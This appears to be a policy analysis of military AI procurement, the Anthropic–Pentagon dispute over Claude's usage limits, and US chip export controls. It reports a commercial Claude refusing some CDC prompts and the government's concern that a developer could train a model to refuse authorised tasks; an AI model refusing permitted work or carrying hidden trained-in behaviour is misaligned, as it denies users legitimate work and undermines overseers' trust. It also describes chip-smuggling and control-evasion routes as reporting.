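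Even an authority that knows about a sale has little guidance on whether to allow it. Treaties require it to refuse help with nuclear weapons, but no comparable agreement defines which military uses of AI are too dangerous. Brockmann mentions Lavender, a system Israel has used in selecting targets, as part of an unsettled debate. He proposes that governments specify which uses need strict control, such as fully autonomous weapons.

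The AI Act excludes systems with an exclusively military purpose, which are the systems that export control lists cover best. A general-purpose model used by an army falls largely outside both, because the AI Act does not govern the military use and the lists do not describe the model. When an army buys from a company in its own country, there is usually no export to license, so the remaining rules are the buyer's own.

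### What a defence buyer can demand

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves much open to interpretation.

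To put that phrase into practice, the 2023 text requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from review, such as those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under human supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

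The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a general-purpose model that just drafts a list of targets for an officer probably needs no senior review. It is also an internal order that binds only the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These are political commitments that each country carries out for itself. A ministry can give them legal force by writing them into a contract. For governability, for example, the contract could require a way to switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

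The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the security checks that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went through to supply the US government. The Pentagon granted it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud-security approvals for unclassified information. Before a new Claude model goes into operational use, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

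Like the AI Act's conformity assessment, this testing comes before use. But the Pentagon sets the standard and can reject a product without proving a breach of any law.

### The dispute over two uses of Claude

Anthropic later quarrelled over Claude's terms of use with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

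According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not enforce these two limits by technical means. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, the company could not change it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not have met his concern.

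The Pentagon argued that the government decides how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic had offered exceptions that would require officials to call the company in real time. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

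On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The company was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

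### The designation and its effects

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried about hidden flaws in equipment from a global supply chain. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees.

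The newer statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate its design or operation. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days after receiving an exclusion notice to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the notice.

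Anthropic received notice on 4 March. A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon components to remove the company's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defence companies. The formal determination was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington. By then the company had sued in two courts.

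Civilian agencies acted before the Pentagon had finished its paperwork. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury, the State Department and others followed within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

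### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged its designation under the older statute in California and its designation under the newer one in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the Washington case. MeriTalk reported that, in practice, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep buying it.

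On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the facts did not meet the statute's definition, because Congress had meant it to cover covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms.

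The Pentagon's reasons had changed during the case. Michael's memorandum of 2 March warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. When it became clear that the company had no access to installed models, the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left a lack of trust as their remaining reason.

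Lin also found procedural failures. The file contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

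The D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks that the department considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 law. The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. According to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the ruling differed from Lin's because it attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech.

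Part of the conflict comes from the wording of the statutes. An openly stubborn supplier fits more easily under "any person" who may "manipulate" a product than under "an adversary" who may "subvert" a system. Katsas's worry also has some technical basis. Testing may miss behaviour that a developer has trained into a model, and a company that objects to a use has a motive to train its model to refuse it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem and nobody at the agency alleged malice.

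This is a good reason for an army to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch, but it is a weaker reason for the designation. The government argued that ordinary procurement rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum never raised this concern, and that existing rules already bar contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has debarred.

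On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

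The request for a rehearing was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal in the California case.

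The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. That would go beyond what the ruling requires, but a company may find it simpler than proving that no employee used Claude on a Pentagon project.

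### What procurement power can reach

A defence buyer can set rules for its own use of a general-purpose model, a use that the AI Act excludes and export control seldom covers. It can do this whether or not the model is on a control list or exceeds a computing threshold. The buyer can test each version, reject an update and require subcontractors to meet its conditions.

A large buyer's influence also exceeds its legal powers. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Law firms still advised clients to reconsider their dealings with the company, and Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce such an order quietly by not renewing the contracts of contractors that ignored it.

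Defence buyers can impose procurement rules only on companies that want their contracts. The Pentagon could not use those rules to stop Anthropic from selling Claude to a bank or a foreign army. When the government wanted two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it used export controls.

A buyer can also remove safeguards as easily as it can add them. The Pentagon wrote both Directive 3000.09, which asks for human judgement in the use of force, and the "any lawful use" clause, which forbids suppliers to set narrower limits. A civilian who fears surveillance or a mistaken strike is not a party to the contract and generally cannot enforce it. A supplier can't do much by refusing, either. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the department, so Anthropic's refusal may have affected which model the Pentagon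 uses more than what it uses AI for.

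## US limits on AI chips for China

The Pentagon cannot use its contracts to restrain Chinese AI developers, so the US government has relied mainly on limiting their access to chips. Its licence requirement for exporting the fastest AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, is the longest-running export control aimed at AI.

Training a large model takes thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. Most come from Nvidia, an American company that designs the chips and pays TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, to make them. The direct-product rule lets BIS control the chips even though they are made abroad.

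### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Before October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the Entity List against particular Chinese organisations, including some whose supercomputers it linked to nuclear weapons work, but an ordinary Chinese internet company could still buy the best chips on the market. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put the chips themselves on the control list. BIS justified the change by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and track its citizens.

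BIS already had catch-all controls on many of the military uses. When it explained a companion control on Americans who help Chinese chip factories, it said that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made forbidden uses hard to recognise. The same reasoning applies to the chips, because if exporters cannot tell which Chinese buyers work for the army, a government that wants to keep chips from the army has to keep them from every buyer in China, including companies with only civilian uses such as video recommendation.

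The 2022 rule created two control-list entries, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them, so an exporter cannot avoid the licence by shipping the chips inside a server. BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them unless the applicant gave it a reason not to.

Originally, 3A090 covered only chips that were fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept its chips' processing speed, cut the data link to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. This workaround was lawful and lasted about a year, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the data-link test with a test of performance density.

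The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries besides China. For most of them, BIS presumed approval, but it presumed denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore faced the same presumption of denial as its parent.

### The formula, worked for two chips

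Entry 3A090 measures a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically do per second at its peak. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chip makers count this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the number of operations per second on the chip's datasheet, in trillions. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Many AI chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the two results comparable. If they still differ, the higher one counts.

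The rule uses a chip's ordinary, dense speed, not the doubled speed that datasheets often advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's modern logic circuits. Without a density test, a company could cut a large chip into several small ones, each below the threshold, and wire them together again. In the 2023 text, chips for data centres fall into two bands:

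- **3A090.a** covers a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b** covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters could send lower-band data-centre chips to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first and it did not object.

The calculation below is for the H100, which most leading American developers were using in 2023, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule.

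| | H100 | H20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trillion operations per second, 16-bit, dense | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Area of the chip | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |
| Result | 3A090.a, at more than three times the threshold of 4,800 | In neither band |

The H20 was almost certainly designed to stay just outside the lower band. Two trillion more operations per second would have given it a TPP of exactly 2,400, enough to put it in that band given its density of 2.9.

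The H20 was also a better chip than its TPP suggests, because TPP counts only arithmetic speed. A language model reads its weights from memory for each new piece of text it generates, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when running one. The H20's memory moves about 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100's. The H20 was slow for training large models but very good for running existing ones.

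### The H20: a licence by letter, then a reversal

The US government restricted the H20 without changing the formula. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence for export to China, as would any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Five days later it told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly in stock and orders for a chip it had designed to comply with US export rules.

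The US government reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip within three months. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences to sell the chip, which had not changed. In August, President Trump said the company would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. The payment was legally odd because the 2018 export statute forbids fees for licence applications. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule implementing the payment.

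By then the Chinese government was also objecting. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s, a negligible amount for a company of its size.

### The H200 and its conditions

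In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. A BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B200, do not. The memory limit fills a gap that the H20 had exposed in the TPP formula, which does not count memory speed.

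To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- exports to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from American users;
- the total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau is at most half of what American customers have received of the same product;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no such user will get remote access to them;
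- the buyer screens its own customers, and BIS has a list of any intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places;
- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them to customers missing from the application, unless BIS agrees;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment, inside the United States.

The half-share limit is looser than it sounds because it runs from the date the product first went on sale to American customers, who had been buying H200s for more than a year before the rule. The laboratory test is strict, but it can confirm only that the chip is no faster than the exporter says. BIS depends on what the exporter learns from its customer for nearly everything that happens after delivery, though it reserves the right to check.

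Testing H200 chips in the United States also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff on them, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they have to be imported for the test before they go to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a tariff on imports avoids that ban.

BIS expected about a hundred more applications a year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. If he did, that is hard to reconcile with a policy that relies on careful review of each case.

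### Beijing holds back the approved chips

US approval was not enough to bring Nvidia's H200 chips into China in large numbers. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had licences in July 2026 but deliveries were still negligible. In August, Beijing began issuing its own import permits. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

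According to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), by mid-November Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping any, without giving a reason.

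The figures for Hong Kong and for Nvidia's revenue are hard to reconcile. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 per chip, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not recorded most of the stored chips as licensed sales to China in that quarter, or the count is too high.

At the end of November 2026, a Chinese company could in principle get an H200 with permission from both governments, but Nvidia was not shipping any. Licence applications for Blackwell data-centre chips above the January limits still faced a presumption of denial.

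### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese developers have other ways to get computing power, and much of the evidence about the controls turns on how large these are.

Smugglers do get restricted chips into China. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China and other forbidden destinations. According to US prosecutors, people in the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but its range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, which is too wide to show how well the controls work.

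A company can also evade the controls by having a controlled chip made under someone else's name. In 2024 researchers who took apart an AI processor from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, found circuits made by TSMC, although BIS had barred Huawei from using TSMC since 2020. The order had apparently come through another Chinese company. In January 2025 BIS told chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a unless it has approved the designer or there is other good evidence that they don't.

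Chinese companies also bought chips through subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports, and some sellers seem to have concluded that a Chinese company's branch abroad no longer needed a licence. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese firms had obtained Blackwell chips this way in countries such as Malaysia. BIS responded with guidance that the licence requirement for these branches had been in place since 2023. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the guidance let "bona fide" data centres keep using the chips they already had but did not define the term.

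Renting restricted chips abroad was simpler than acquiring them, and it was generally legal until November 2026 because remote access is not an export. A company in Shenzhen could log in to a data centre in Malaysia and train a model on chips that US rules barred from export to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) blocked much of Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, rather unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The rule applies the licence requirement to the chips and does not redefine a login as an export, which Congress has considered doing in a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*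 (2026) explains that anyone who ships covered chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. A later change of use can also require a licence.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work much better on operators that want Nvidia's next chips than on those content with what they have. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers diversion from those countries a risk. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

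The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Part of that loss would presumably come from non-Chinese customers deterred by the new paperwork. Still, if the forecast is even roughly right, Chinese demand for chips abroad had become much larger than Nvidia's direct sales to China.

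### Did the controls slow China down?

Supporters of the controls say that they have kept Chinese developers short of computing power. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Estimates of total capacity also support the supporters' claim. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could trace, and China about 15 per cent. But its data covered at most a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons to conceal their machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also puts the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent.

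Critics reply that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it had lacked. They made this argument from the start. In the comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about the US acting alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

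China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency the next year. But while Nvidia's chips were freely on sale, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy worse domestic chips with worse software. The critics' case is strongest on this point, because the controls may have changed what private companies bought even if they did not change the government's goals.

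Both sides can be right, because the controls could leave China with less computing power in 2026 but more in 2032 than it would have had without them. At any given date, they have reduced China's computing power if the foreign chips they kept out could do more work than the extra domestic chips they caused China to make.

China's supply of AI chips is still limited by how many it can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 200,000 of them would have a combined TPP of about 2.5 billion. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would have about 9.5 billion. Kessler had a reason to give a low estimate, and Huawei was reported to be planning about 600,000 910Cs for 2026, but even those would have a lower combined TPP than the H200s in Hong Kong.

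Beijing itself kept the stockpiled chips out, which is also evidence of its motives. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If Beijing pursued self-reliance only in response to American refusals, it should have relaxed when Washington began to allow sales. It did not, which suggests that the policy no longer depends on those refusals. A critic can fairly answer that Beijing learned not to depend on American permission after three years of refusals, followed by two reversals over the H20 within four months.

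The performance of Chinese models is weaker evidence about the effect of the chip limits than it looks. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished six or seven times. This gap in hacking ability could come from differences in computing power, data, staff or training methods.

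Chinese models can be trained on American chips, so a good model does not show that the controls failed to hold back China's own hardware. DeepSeek trained the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough on about two thousand H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 rule. Technopolis News claims, without giving evidence, that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, and it quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place outside China. If the models were trained on Blackwell chips, their success is evidence of leaks in the controls and says little about Huawei.

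A few kinds of data would do more to separate the two claims:

- Records of where, and on which chips, Chinese developers trained each major model. These would show how much of their progress rests on domestic hardware.
- Yearly output of working Chinese AI chips, measured in TPP and not in units, with a separate count of those that use foreign-made circuits or memory.
- A comparison with kinds of chips that the United States never restricted but China also subsidised. If Chinese makers gained ground equally fast there, the controls probably did not cause the gains in AI chips.
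- What Chinese companies buy when both governments let them choose. The H200 could have provided this test, but Beijing's limits spoiled it.

Chinese companies and the Chinese government hold most of this information, and the November rule gives foreign data centres a new reason to be discreet about their customers.

### What happens to a chip after the sale

The same H200 chip can be used to screen X-rays or simulate a warhead. An export licence describes how buyers plan to use the chip when they apply, but nothing in the chip holds them to that plan. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists the assumptions behind the controls: that someone can check how a chip is used after sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a barred user from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide no way to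 do any of these things.

There are partial checks on how chips are used. Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips and for how long, for billing. In tests at cooperative sites, software that analysed power use and network traffic could recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but Ansari found no systematic tests against users who were trying to hide it. Recognising training also doesn't reveal what the model is for.

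Engineers have proposed building meters into chips to count operations and stop the chip at a licensed limit. H100s already contain counters for some of this, but Nvidia built them to help find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate that Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough to matter. It would not restrict chips already in China.

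The EU's AI Act cannot fill this gap because it regulates AI systems and models, not chips. Selling H200s creates no duties under the Act, whether the buyer is in France or China. The Act also does not regulate how providers get their chips, so a model trained on smuggled hardware can be sold in the EU if its provider meets the usual duties. European limits on hardware come from export law, such as the Dutch controls on chipmaking machines.

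The Act does count computing power, but at a later point. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the rules on systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a total, whereas TPP is based on a speed, and the two can be compared. A data centre at the new American limit of 12 million TPP can do 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it keeps up 40 per cent of that, which is realistic for a large training run, it reaches the European threshold in:

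10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

That is a little over a year, or about half as long with 8-bit numbers. So a Chinese company that rents just under the American limit at one site could still train a model that the EU treats as potentially dangerous, though slowly by current standards. The AI Office would learn of the model only if the company put it on the EU market. Ansari notes that the office would then have to rely on the company's own count of the operations.

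## The 2025 US rule that put countries in tiers

In its last week, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. This export control required a licence to send the fastest AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. It sorted countries into tiers that determined who could get the chips and weights, and on what terms.

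BIS thought the older controls had gaps. Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover, and model weights seemed even harder to contain because anyone with a copy can send it anywhere instantly. BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits from trusted users having the same models, so it did not ban exports outright.

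The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

### Three groups of countries

The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists eighteen favoured allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden).

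| Group | Fastest AI chips | Closed weights above the compute threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The eighteen allies | No licence if the buyer certified that it would follow the conditions | No licence if the weights stayed in a secure facility |
| Most other countries, such as Poland, Israel and Singapore | Licence, normally granted up to a national cap | Licence, normally refused, except for companies from the allied group |
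| Macau and states under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

The rule treated a company according to both its own location and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. A Chinese-owned data centre in France counted as Chinese. A Polish-owned data centre in Germany would have needed a licence for a large order of chips, while a German-owned one there could have received the same order without a licence.

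The national cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP (the chip rules' measure of processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s per country. A government could get its cap raised by up to 100 per cent by giving the United States security assurances.

The cap was looser than that number suggests, because several routes went around it:

- A company could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted only licensed chips towards the cap, so these orders did not use it up.
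- A data-centre company that BIS had vetted for one country could install about 40,000 H100s' worth of chips there in early 2025, rising to 320,000 by 2027. These did not count towards the cap either.
- A vetted company from the United States or an allied country could build data centres in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the US and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

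One vetted company could therefore eventually install more than six times the national cap. BIS set the limits for these companies about a year behind the computing power it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). The law firm found no precedent in the EAR for telling companies what share of their computing power to keep in which countries.

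### The conditions on data centres

Vetted companies had to accept detailed security rules. Their server rooms could have no windows and needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. The companies had to store controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave those machines through any connection. A company vetted for a single country also had to explain how it could check that its chips were still there, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

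The conditions also required a vetted company to ensure that nobody used its controlled chips for censorship, arbitrary surveillance or other human rights abuses, wherever the data centre was. The AI Act has no equivalent for exports. The American condition would have been hard to police, but BIS could withdraw the company's status and refuse it more chips.

BIS used similar conditions to restrict remote access to chips. It had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The Diffusion Rule kept that position but required buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not, without permission, rent the chips to companies from outside the group for training models above the rule's threshold for weights. Vetted companies could still let customers query a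 finished model over the internet.

### Entry 4E091

The control-list entry for weights, 4E091, covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It did not cover published weights or closed models less capable than the best published model.

The entry also applied to weights produced outside the United States if the developer had trained the model on controlled chips. Most advanced chips are made with some American technology, so Gibson Dunn expected few advanced closed models anywhere to fall outside the entry. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce the entry abroad or that foreign developers would hear of it.

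Suppose a French company trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in France. It could have stored the weights in its own data centre in Poland if that data centre met the security rules. To send them to a Polish customer's data centre, it would have needed a US licence, which BIS would have refused by default. The AI Act treats France and Poland as one market, so supplying the model to that customer would have brought no extra requirements at the border.

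### What each law ranks

The Regulatory Review contrasts ranking countries with ranking risks, but omits that the Diffusion Rule also ranked models by computing power. The restrictions on a ranked model depended on who would receive its weights, while those on chips depended on the recipient and the quantity. A hospital in Warsaw that wanted to read X-rays came under the same national cap on chips as an advertising company on the same street.

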